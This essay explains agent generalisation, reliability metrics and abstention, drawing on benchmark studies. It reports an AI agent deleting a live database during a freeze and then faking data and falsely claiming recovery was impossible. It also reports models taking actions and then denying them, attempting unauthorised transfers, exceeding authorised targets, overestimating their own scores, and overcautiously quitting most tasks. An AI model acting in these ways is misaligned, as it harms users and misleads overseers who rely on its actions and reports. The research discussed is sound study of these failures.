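How often each agent fails also matters. Imagine that out of 1,000 new requests, the memorising agent fails on 900 and the agent with the wrong rule fails on 50. If half of those 50 failures destroy something important, that agent causes 25 serious losses. The memorising agent is safer only if fewer than 25 of its 900 failures, or about 2.8%, are equally destructive. Such a low rate is plausible for an agent that answers questions, but much less so for one that can delete files or make payments.

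A wrong rule is not always dangerous. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples of sums with two unknown values, each showing questions about both values before the answer. When they gave it 6 + 2, it produced the question "What's 6?" before the right answer. It had apparently learned to always include at least one question, which is annoying but harmless.

Nobody knows how often goal misgeneralisation happens in practice. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce it, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. A memorising agent is the safer choice only if it reliably stops when given unfamiliar instructions and stopping is safe, which it isn't for a car on a motorway.

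### Incidents outside the laboratory

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that a "code and action freeze" was also in force. The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin said that the agent then tried to cover up the deletion with invented reports and user data, and that it claimed recovery was impossible. The article *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit did recover the data.

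At least four explanations fit these reports:

| Possible cause | What might have happened | What a repeat could show |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised routine | The agent ran a command that had often followed a similar problem in training | It runs the command whatever the user has said |
| Wrong rule about freezes | It treated the freeze as covering code but not data | It leaves the code alone but still changes data |
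| Wrong priority | It put a working app above the user's instruction | It breaks the freeze only when something seems to be wrong |
| Lost instruction | It no longer took the freeze into account after a long session | It obeys if the user repeats the instruction |

To choose between the possible explanations of the agent's behaviour, someone would have to restore the same model, conversation and files, then run the agent many times with small changes. The press reports relied largely on what Lemkin posted online, including screenshots of the agent's messages.

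The agent's own account doesn't establish why it deleted the data. It said that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a catastrophic failure of judgment, but a language model can produce a plausible human explanation whatever caused its action. The agent had also wrongly claimed that the data couldn't be recovered, which could have done further damage if Lemkin had believed it and stopped looking for a backup.

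The cybersecurity tests in which Claude models got into real systems raise the same difficulty. A model that had learned to attack any system within reach could have passed every earlier test in a closed environment, because all the targets there were part of the exercise. Anthropic's explanation covers what the models did, but not whether they had learned the wrong limits or knew the right ones and ignored them.

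A missing skill can be as deadly as a wrong goal. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road away from a pedestrian crossing. The car was supposed to avoid people, but according to a news report that Armstrong and colleagues cite, its software did not recognise that pedestrians jaywalk. They present the crash as a case of an AI system learning a goal that only resembles the intended one. By Shah and colleagues' definition, it looks more like a missing skill, because a car can't avoid a pedestrian it doesn't recognise. The distinction would matter to an engineer deciding what to fix.

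## Predicting where an agent will fail

Users need to know beforehand which instructions an agent will get wrong. Systematic generalisation would make these failures easier to predict. An agent that follows an instruction by combining rules for its parts should fail mainly where it handles one of those parts badly, so anyone who knows which parts give it trouble can work out which instructions are risky.

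### From the parts to the whole

Suppose someone tells a robot to move the red cup gently from the low shelf to the tray. The instruction has four parts: the object, the manner, the starting place and the destination. A tester finds that the robot gets each part right in 98% of attempts. If the four kinds of failure are independent, the chance of getting everything right is

0.98⁴ ≈ 0.92

A success rate of about 92% would mean that the robot loses nothing by combining the parts, while a rate of only 70% would mean that combining them causes additional failures. The tester can narrow down the cause by trying the parts in pairs. Each pair should succeed about 96% of the time (0.98²). Suppose five of the six pairs do, but "gently" and "low shelf" together succeed only 73% of the time. That pair explains the whole drop, because 0.73 × 0.98² ≈ 0.70.

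This reasoning also reduces the amount of testing needed. If the office robot handles its five slots independently, 40 success rates, one for each value of each slot, are enough to predict how it will do on all 32,768 instructions. A lookup agent can't be summarised this way, because its success on one instruction doesn't help predict its success on any other.

Failures are often not independent. Poor light that hides the cup may hide the tray too, and when failures coincide, the whole instruction succeeds more often than the calculation predicts. The robot would succeed 98% of the time if all four kinds of failure always coincided, and 92% of the time if they never did, since it would then fail 4 × 2% = 8% of the time. With parts this reliable, the independence assumption hardly matters, and no pattern of coincidence can bring the score down to 70%. The assumption matters much more with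 weaker parts. Four parts that each succeed 80% of the time give 41% if their failures are independent, but any result from 20% to 80% is possible if they are not.

A score below this range means the success rates of the parts have changed. The robot may grip gently when standing upright but not when reaching down to a low shelf, so the 98% the tester measured for "gently" no longer applies. The model that solved nearly all its single tasks but little more than half of its four-task sequences must have had a problem of this kind, because otherwise it would have solved at least 90% of the sequences, however its failures on single tasks overlapped. An agent can also do better than the calculation predicts if it notices an early mistake and corrects it.

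The comparison needs enough data, because with 100 attempts at each part and 100 at the whole instruction, a gap of about seven points could be due to chance. The tester should also score understanding separately from movement, as RoboFollow does.

### Measuring reliability

The calculation also assumes that each part has a stable success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures that show how far this is true of an agent, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The general approach comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

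*Outcome consistency* measures whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task:

C_out = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task t. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The two agents below have the same success rate but very different consistency:

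| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Success rate | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 53% | (1 + 0.04 + 1)/3 = 0.68 |
| Agent B | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 53% | (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.36)/3 = 0.25 |

Inconsistency limits how well anyone can predict an agent. If these shares are the agents' true success rates, a forecaster who knows them and always predicts the more likely result will be right 87% of the time about agent A and 73% about agent B. Using only five runs also makes an agent look somewhat more consistent than it is. An agent with an even chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average, not 0.

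*Prompt robustness* compares an agent's accuracy on reworded instructions with its accuracy on the originals:

R_prompt = min(Acc_reworded / Acc_original, 1)

An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 60% when its instructions are reworded scores 0.75. An agent with a rule for cancelling subscriptions should respond in the same way to "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", so a low score can indicate memorised instructions. A high score is weaker evidence, because the formula compares only totals. An agent that solves tasks 1 to 8 out of ten with the original wording and tasks 3 to 10 with the new wording scores 1, even though its results changed with the wording on four tasks.

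Two further measures concern an agent's stated confidence. *Calibration* is how closely the confidence matches the success rate. To calculate it, Rabanser and colleagues sort the N tasks into groups by confidence:

P_cal = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |y_b − c_b|

Group b has n_b tasks, an average confidence of c_b and a success rate of y_b. *Discrimination* is how well the confidence separates successes from failures. It is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success. Imagine two agents that each succeed at three tasks and fail the fourth. With only four tasks, we can treat them as one group:

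| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 (failed) | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C's confidence | 72% | 74% | 76% | 78% | 1 | 0 |
| Agent D's confidence | 28% | 26% | 24% | 22% | 0.5 | 1 |

Agent C's average confidence is 75%, exactly its success rate, so it is useful for estimating how many answers are wrong. It doesn't help find which ones, because agent C is most confident about the task it fails. Agent D is far too pessimistic, but someone with time to check only one answer would find the failure by checking the one agent D is least confident about.

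Rabanser and colleagues use a third measure, the Brier score, for overall predictability. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Agent C scores 0.80 and agent D scores 0.58, so an agent that is worse at picking out its own failures can still get the higher score.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the rate of rule violations and their average severity. An agent that does something very harmful in one run out of 100 still scores 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues therefore report safety separately, so that good scores on the other measures can't hide rare disasters.

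### Small gains in reliability

The researchers applied the measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent serves airline customers. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data.

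Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had shown they could do. They tended to choose similar actions on each attempt but take them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task.

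The models coped well with broken tools and changed data formats. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, though the effect varied widely between models and the latest ones generally did somewhat better. This is consistent with the models having partly memorised instructions, but doesn't prove that they did, since a paraphrase can also slightly change what an instruction means.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. So a recent model may give a good estimate of how many tasks it will fail without being able to tell which ones. The project's dashboard still showed this pattern in late November 2026, under *Key Findings* on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

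Some of an agent's apparent unpredictability comes from errors in the tests. The airline part of τ-bench had 50 tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26 for their main results. Predictability scores were better on these than on the full set, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

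The findings come from only two benchmarks, each run with one harness, and an AI judge assessed the safety violations. The newest models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the study doesn't show how consistent the strongest agents of late 2026 are.

### What people expect after seeing an answer

Most users try a model on a few questions and guess what else it can do, without ever calculating such scores. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this guess the *human generalisation function*, which gives a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly after seeing how it answered another.

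Researchers collected 18,972 examples of people judging a language model's abilities, covering 79 kinds of task, from history and law to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely the model was to answer a question correctly, saw its response to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict them from the text of the questions.

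These beliefs matter because people choose what to use a model for. If h(x) is the share of questions of type x that someone gives the model, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers that type correctly and 0 if it doesn't, then its success rate in use is

Σ h(x) t(x)

Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user realises this and asks it nothing else. It will be right every time. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Its user sees it solve some hard problems, trusts it with all three subjects, and asks about each equally often, so it is right only two-thirds of the time. The second model is more capable, but it makes more mistakes in use because its abilities don't follow the pattern its user expects.

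Vafa and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared real models with people's expectations. Larger models matched the expectations better when little was at stake. But when the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people would choose for them, because a few good answers had made people too confident.

### Are easy questions safe?

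People might avoid this problem by giving a model only questions that seem easy. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested that idea on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and everyday tasks such as rearranging a schedule. The researchers rated each question by how likely people thought it was that an average person would get it wrong.

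The models made more errors on questions people considered harder, so people's sense of difficulty was some guide. But the models in general had no level of difficulty at which errors were improbable. GPT-4 came close on the science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. It improved over GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones.

Mistakes also became harder to notice. Early models often gave no real answer, while later ones more often gave a plausible wrong one. People checking the answers often accepted wrong ones as correct. Only easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were reasonably safe, mostly because they are easy to check.

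Both studies tested models that are now old, and neither included today's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Newer models do better on at least some easy questions. In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* (2026), o1-mini and GPT-5 correctly answered every question in a set of short comprehension puzzles that other researchers had designed to trip models up. That result counts against the idea that errors on easy questions are unavoidable, but it covers only one narrow kind of question.

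The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still describes leading systems as "jagged" across a wider range of work, because they do very well on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks. The low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured also means an agent that completed a task yesterday may fail it today. The exact error rates from 2024 are out of date, but it remains risky to assume that a model can do a task because it seems easy or because the model has done something harder.

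### Scoring tasks by what they demand

Lexin Zhou, who led the 2024 study, also led an attempt to measure difficulty instead of guessing it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature*, 2026) introduced ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". It scores each question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science. The scores run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more.

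GPT-4o scored the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each scale, following written descriptions of the levels. Its scores agreed closely with those of five people who scored a sample of the questions. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. For each model and scale, they plotted how the success rate fell as the demand rose, using only questions whose other demands were no higher than the one being plotted. The model's ability on that scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

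Because tasks and models are scored on the same scales, the scores can explain results that otherwise seem contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output had ability scores of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has demands of only 2 and 1 on those scales, and the model got 90.5% of them right. Questions from the hard part of OlymMATH, which is based on mathematics olympiads, have demands of around 4 or 5, and it got 13.3% right. Both benchmarks are meant to test mathematical reasoning, but a model's score on one is little help in predicting its score on the other unless their demands have been measured.

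Two of the scales are directly relevant to systematic generalisation. *Atypicality* measures how unusual a question is, because a model may have memorised the answer to a common one. *Volume* applies when a tester combines many simple items. Ten easy additions require no more mathematical ability than one, but a model that gets each right 98% of the time will get all ten right only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). The Volume scale accounts for this, so testers don't mistake the accumulated errors for weak arithmetic.

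To predict success on a single question, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each language model. It received the 18 demands and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They compared it with two predictors that worked from the question's text. The table gives discrimination, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, as an average that gives more weight to the more accurate models:

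| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand scales | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model trained on the text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Numerical summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

All three predictors do well on familiar tasks, but the demand scales lose less accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The scales are also better calibrated on new benchmarks, with an average error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 for the trained language model. Discrimination of 0.75 means that, given one question the model will get right and one it will get wrong, the predictor ranks them correctly three times out of four. This is useful for deciding which answers to check, but not enough to rely on any single prediction.

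On new benchmarks, reasoning models were harder to predict than the largest ordinary models. Discrimination fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, and from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1. Zhou and colleagues think their collection had too few very hard questions to show where the strongest models fail.

Microsoft's article about the project, *ADeLe*, reports that the predictions were about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This may refer to discrimination on familiar tasks, which was 0.88 and 0.87 for these models. If it is instead the share of correct predictions, part of it would be easy to achieve, because always predicting success would be right for the 71% of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly.

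ADeLe has so far been used to make predictions about language models that answer questions, not agents that take long series of actions. Its scales also describe what a task demands, not which combinations a model has practised. Two instructions with identical demands could therefore get the same prediction even if the model had memorised one of them, unless the Atypicality score reflected that difference.

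### Extending the scales

Other researchers have since built on ADeLe. *Scales++* (2025) uses the demand scores to choose a small set of test questions that can stand in for a large benchmark. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) relates the scales to human levels of ability.

An agent's behaviour depends on its tendencies as well as its ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) calls these tendencies *propensities*, and they include avoiding risk and answering without knowing. More ability always helps, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. For example, an agent might have to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15, but a very cautious agent takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500.

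Each task therefore has an *ideal band* between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. If θ is the strength of the agent's tendency, the chance of success is

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The first σ is close to 0 when the tendency is too weak, and the second when it is too strong. The parameter a controls how sharply success falls at the limits, and A makes P equal 1 in the middle of the band. At either limit, P is about 0.5. Without an upper limit, the formula becomes an ordinary ability curve.

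Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested this on six families of language models, pushing the models towards one extreme or the other of each propensity. A propensity measured on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and combining propensities with abilities gave better predictions than using either alone. This is a step towards predicting behaviour as well as skill, although the tests were simple multiple-choice questions that the researchers wrote to bring out each propensity.

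*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used AI judges to predict the abilities of models from the following half-year. The predictions were consistently good in coding and cybersecurity, but in mathematics and science they were no better than a simple baseline in four of the ten periods tested. One of these failures came in early 2025, when the first reasoning models were much better at mathematics than the judges had predicted. Predictions based on past models are least reliable when developers change how they build new ones.

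### Agents that forecast their own scores

An agent might be the best judge of its own work, because it knows more about that work than an outside observer does. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 26 engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database, rebuilding machine parts from drawings and designing an aircraft. The agents had 4 to 18 hours per task and could check their work on the cases provided. A separate program then scored the work on hidden cases. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is an estimate of the best result current technology allows.

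All 14 models overestimated their hidden scores, by 21 points on average. They also gave ranges that should have contained the hidden score 80% of the time, but the score fell within the range in only 55% of runs and below it in 44%.

The agents went wrong mostly by underestimating how much harder the hidden cases would be. On the 21 tasks that allowed a comparison, their work scored 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the provided ones, but they expected a drop of only 5.5 points. As in AgentSWE, some of the work fitted the provided cases too closely. Gemini 4 Argon rebuilt two example machine parts perfectly, then scored 0.14 and 0 out of 1 on hidden parts of the same kinds.

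The drop was larger when the hidden cases differed by design from the provided ones. On the nine tasks where both came from the same distribution, it averaged 10.6 points, and on five of them it was at most 3.1. On the tasks where they differed by design, it averaged 23.8. In two of these, the work had to carry over to machines or regions that the agents had no data on, and the agents forecast scores of 75 to 82 but got 24 to 33.

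In half the runs, the agent mentioned that its work might not generalise, but its forecasts were no more accurate in those runs. Cole and colleagues also gave agents an extra hour on two tasks and told some of them to test each change on the provided cases. The agents told to test kept their original work more often but didn't score any higher.

The agents were much better at comparing versions of their own work. On average, the version they submitted scored less than two points below their best from that run. Forecasts also helped to choose between separate attempts at the same task. Choosing the attempt with the highest forecast gave 41% of the improvement that someone who knew the hidden scores could have achieved.

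These agents could rank their work but were badly calibrated, the reverse of what Rabanser and colleagues found. The results need not conflict, because the two studies tested different things. Choosing between two versions of a database engine is easier than telling which of many unrelated tasks one has failed. A model can also be well calibrated on tasks that resemble its training but far too confident about new conditions.

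Cole and colleagues excluded tasks on which leading models already did well, so the average error may be smaller in ordinary engineering. But the models they tested included some of the strongest available in late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so the overconfidence is not limited to older systems.

### Who can predict what

The best predictor of failure depends on what someone needs to know. A tester can measure how often an agent fails at familiar work, and a well-calibrated model may give a reasonable estimate itself. Predicting which tasks the agent will fail is harder. Demand scales help predict failure on individual questions, even in benchmarks they were not fitted to. A user who has seen only a few answers is likely to trust a capable model too much.

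New combinations are predictable only if the agent handles the parts in the same way wherever they occur. A tester can check this by comparing how the agent handles a combination with how it handles each part, but has to try at least some combinations first. Nobody has shown that they can reliably predict an agent's success under conditions that differ from all the available cases, and in OWE-Bench the agents greatly overestimated how well they would do under such conditions. A company could reasonably let an agent choose the best version of its own work, but someone else should decide whether that version is ready to use, after trying it on cases the agent has not seen.

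## Recognising a new situation and then asking or stopping

A developer can limit the damage an agent does in new situations, even if nobody can predict how well it will perform in them. The agent can work alone on familiar tasks and, when a task is unfamiliar, hand over to a person or fall back on a safe default, such as leaving files unchanged. Researchers use *abstention* to mean declining to act, or asking for help, instead of guessing. Abstention seems to avoid the problem of generalisation, because the agent only has to recognise that a task is new and doesn't have to do it correctly.

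### When acting is worth the risk

Suppose that a success is worth G, a failure costs L, and stopping costs nothing. If the agent succeeds with probability p, acting is worth on average

pG − (1 − p)L

This is positive only if

p > L / (G + L)

When a failure does as much harm as a success does good, the agent should act whenever it is more likely than not to succeed. When a failure does 50 times as much harm, the agent should act only if its probability of success is above 50/51, or about 98%.

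The formula uses the true chance of success, but the agent has only its own estimate. Suppose it is 99% confident of succeeding at a new kind of task. It calculates that acting is worth 0.99G − 0.01 × 50G = 0.49G, so it goes ahead. If it actually succeeds 80% of the time, the average result per action is 0.8G − 0.2 × 50G = −9.2G.

The threshold also depends on what happens when the agent stops. If a person then does the task correctly, but involving them reduces the gain G by c, the agent should act alone only if p > 1 − c/(G + L). With L = 50G and c = 0.1G, that threshold is 99.8%. The smaller c is, the more often the agent should ask. If nobody can take over and stopping does damage D, the threshold falls to (L − D)/(G + L). With L still 50G and D = 40G, the agent should go ahead even if its chance of success is only 20%.

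### Ten thousand tasks

Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 tasks, of which 200 are new to it. A detector catches 90% of the new ones and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others:

| | Sent to a person | Left to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 180 | 20 |
| Familiar tasks | 490 | 9,310 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 |

People now handle 670 tasks instead of 10,000. At five minutes each, that is about 56 hours of work, which may well be worth it. If the agent gets familiar tasks right and people get everything right, catching each of the 180 tasks replaces an average loss of 9.2G with a gain of G. The total improvement is 1,836G, so the 670 reviews are worthwhile if each costs less than about 2.7G.

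That calculation assumes that the reviewers stay alert. Nearly three-quarters of the alarms they check are false, and people who keep finding nothing wrong may start approving tasks without looking. If they approve one in ten of the new tasks that the detector flagged, another 18 go ahead, almost as many as the detector missed. The problem is worse when new tasks are rarer. With only 20 new tasks in 10,000, the same detector would raise 517 alarms, of which only 18 would be genuine.

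If the agent got 80% of the 20 missed tasks right, they would lead to four failures on average and a net loss of 184G. The true loss could easily be higher, because a detector tends to miss new tasks that look familiar, and an agent is most likely to apply an old routine confidently to those tasks. One of the four failures might also be the deletion of a live database, which would do far more damage than the average failure.

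A developer can reduce L as well as improve the detector. If deleted files stay recoverable for a month, L might fall from 50G to 2G. The threshold for acting then drops to 67%, and the agent that is right 80% of the time gains 0.4G per action on average.

### An agenda built on caution

"AI safety via generalization and caution", a research agenda pursued by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere, treats unfamiliar situations as inevitable and studies how agents can detect them and what they should do next. It starts from the point that training can leave the right action undetermined. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on a clear counter may find a vase in its way. Its training is compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or irrelevant, so the robot needs more information and can't work out what to do just by generalising better from the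 same data. If agents ask for help when they need it, one person may be able to supervise many of them.

Researchers have proved mathematically that an agent can avoid irreversible mistakes by asking a mentor, and that over time its performance approaches the mentor's while it asks less and less often. A second result requires no mentor, but it relies on stronger assumptions and a safe fallback, such as doing nothing.

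The experiments show that new situations can be hard to detect. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) returned to CoinRun, the game in which an agent learned to run right instead of getting the coin. When their agent asked for help, a second agent that had trained with moved coins chose the first agent's next action. The researchers ran 1,000 levels for each experiment and compared methods for deciding when to ask, with each method asking equally often.

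Five methods made the agent ask when it was unsure which action to take. All five did better than never asking, but the requests mostly came at the far right wall, after the agent had passed the coin and the level had failed to end. Two other methods made the agent ask when either the image or its internal representation of the image was unusual. They did better than the first five, but no better than asking at random moments. Random requests are spread throughout the level, so some come while the agent can still reach the coin.

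To see whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask, and these did far better than every other method. The program given the image asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The program given only the agent's internal representation asked less often with a coin (6.1%) than without one (13.4%), and seemed to use ledges as its cue. The agent had probably never learned to represent the coin, which fits what Langosco and colleagues found about their agent, and an agent can't flag something as unfamiliar if it has been trained to ignore it.

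This result comes from one game and one training algorithm, and internal signals can work well when the network represents what matters. In *Knowing When to Quit*, a small "confidence meter" reads a language model's internal state as it works through a mathematics problem and stops the model when success looks unlikely. On the hardest problems, this nearly doubled the accuracy of the answers the model gave.

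### Telling agents when to quit

The agenda's experiment with language models tested a simpler kind of caution. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 144 scenarios, with another language model simulating tools such as bank accounts and door locks. Every instruction was well meant but left out something important. In one example, the agent is asked to grant Alice Smith access for a delivery but doesn't have enough information to be sure it has the right person. A language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

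The researchers compared an ordinary prompt with two others. One added that the agent could quit at any time. The other said it must quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences, or if it lacked the information or knowledge to act safely. A researcher who knew nothing about the test wrote the conditions for quitting.

| Added to the prompt | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
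| Permission to quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Conditions for quitting | +0.40 | −0.03 |

Permission to quit had little effect on its own, so the models apparently had a strong tendency to carry on. Behind the averages, the models differed widely. With the stated conditions, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the scenarios and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. GPT-5 quit only 12%, and its score rose from 1.78 to 2.11. Llama 3.1 8B never quit and became slightly less safe.

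Claude 4 Sonnet could abandon most of its tasks and lose almost no helpfulness because its helpfulness score was already low, at 1.05 out of 3 with the ordinary prompt. Every scenario also contained a trap, so the experiment can't show how often the prompt that led it to quit would make an agent abandon harmless work. Taken literally, that prompt would stop nearly everything, because almost any action could have a bad consequence.

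### Agents that should have stopped

A fair test has to penalise needless stopping too. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 263 pairs of tasks, written with the help of language models. One task in each pair is sound. The other is the same except for one change that gives the agent a reason to stop, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or contradictory records. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it goes ahead with the sound task and refuses or asks a question on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero.

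The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. They reached these scores in different ways:

| | Went ahead when it should | Stopped when it should | Product | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.2% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 60.4% | 59.4% |

The products nearly match the actual scores, as expected if acting and stopping were separate skills. Across all 17 models, a model that completed the sound task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop on the other task. This is evidence against the idea that agents automatically become more careful as they become more capable.

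The models weren't noticeably more careful when a mistake would change something. They stopped correctly on 58.5% of the faulty tasks that involved actions such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of those that asked only for information. When the reason to stop came up during the task, the agent had already received it in a tool's output in 74% of the failures and carried on anyway, and a better novelty detector won't help an agent that ignores such warnings.

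Seven models stopped too late, cancelling a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it took the action and then claimed it hadn't. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the payment failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

Liu and colleagues ran each task only once per model, and all the models date from May 2026 or earlier. They also describe a parallel study by Luo, Wen and Wang, *Agentic Abstention: Do Agents Know When to Stop Instead of Act?* (2026). Their study makes some tasks in existing shopping, computer-terminal and question-answering tests impossible, for example by removing the item the agent is supposed to find. It measures whether agents stop and also how quickly they stop, which matters in cases like the cancelled flight.

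### What guessing at questions shows about action

There are newer results for models that answer questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, which Artificial Analysis has since updated. Its *guessing rate*, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

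so it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't produce the right answer. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had given 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5.

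A model with a low rate isn't necessarily the best choice for every purpose, because it may also know less. The firm's net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, so it sets L equal to G. The table also shows the score if each wrong answer lost 50 times as many points as a right one gained. The figures are approximate and are derived from the results in that October article and in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

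| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score, L = G | Net score, L = 50G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | −520 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 54 | −170 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 48 | −800 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 46 | −55 |

Claude Fable 5.2 does best of the four when the penalty for a wrong answer is small, even though it guesses on more than half of the questions it can't get right. When the penalty is large, Gemini 4 Argon loses the least, but all four would do better if they left every question unanswered.

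The rate also depends on the questions. On the earlier version of the test, Gemini 4 Argon had guessed on 15% (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). New models don't always guess less. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on that earlier version (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but on the current version it rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for its successor.

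A high guessing rate is a reason to be wary of an agent built on the model, since the agent may also guess a missing account number instead of asking for it. But a model answering a question only has to decide once whether to answer, and declining changes nothing. An agent can look up what it doesn't know, may discover a problem halfway through a task, and can leave the task half done if it stops.

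A model can stay within its authorised limits and still guess when it doesn't know the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards. GPT-6 Astra did so in none, but it guesses on about half of the questions it can't answer. An agent that is reluctant to guess can also still get work done. At its release, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score on Artificial Analysis's version of AutomationBench, the test of office work, which gives credit only for objectives the agent completes without breaking the rules.

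### Does caution make generalisation unnecessary?

An agent that always recognised a new situation and could always stop safely would never need to get a new task right, but it would have to stop for most instructions, because most are new. If the office robot had trained on 64 of its 32,768 possible instructions, a detector that flagged every unpractised instruction would send 99.8% of the possible instructions to people. A useful detector must let through the new combinations that the robot can handle and flag the rest, so the robot must be able to handle some of them.

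The detector must also work on kinds of novelty that nobody anticipated. Testers can measure its catch rate only on new tasks that someone has collected or invented. The claim that a measured rate of 90% will hold for other new tasks is also a claim about generalisation, and it needs evidence just as claims about the agent's skill do.

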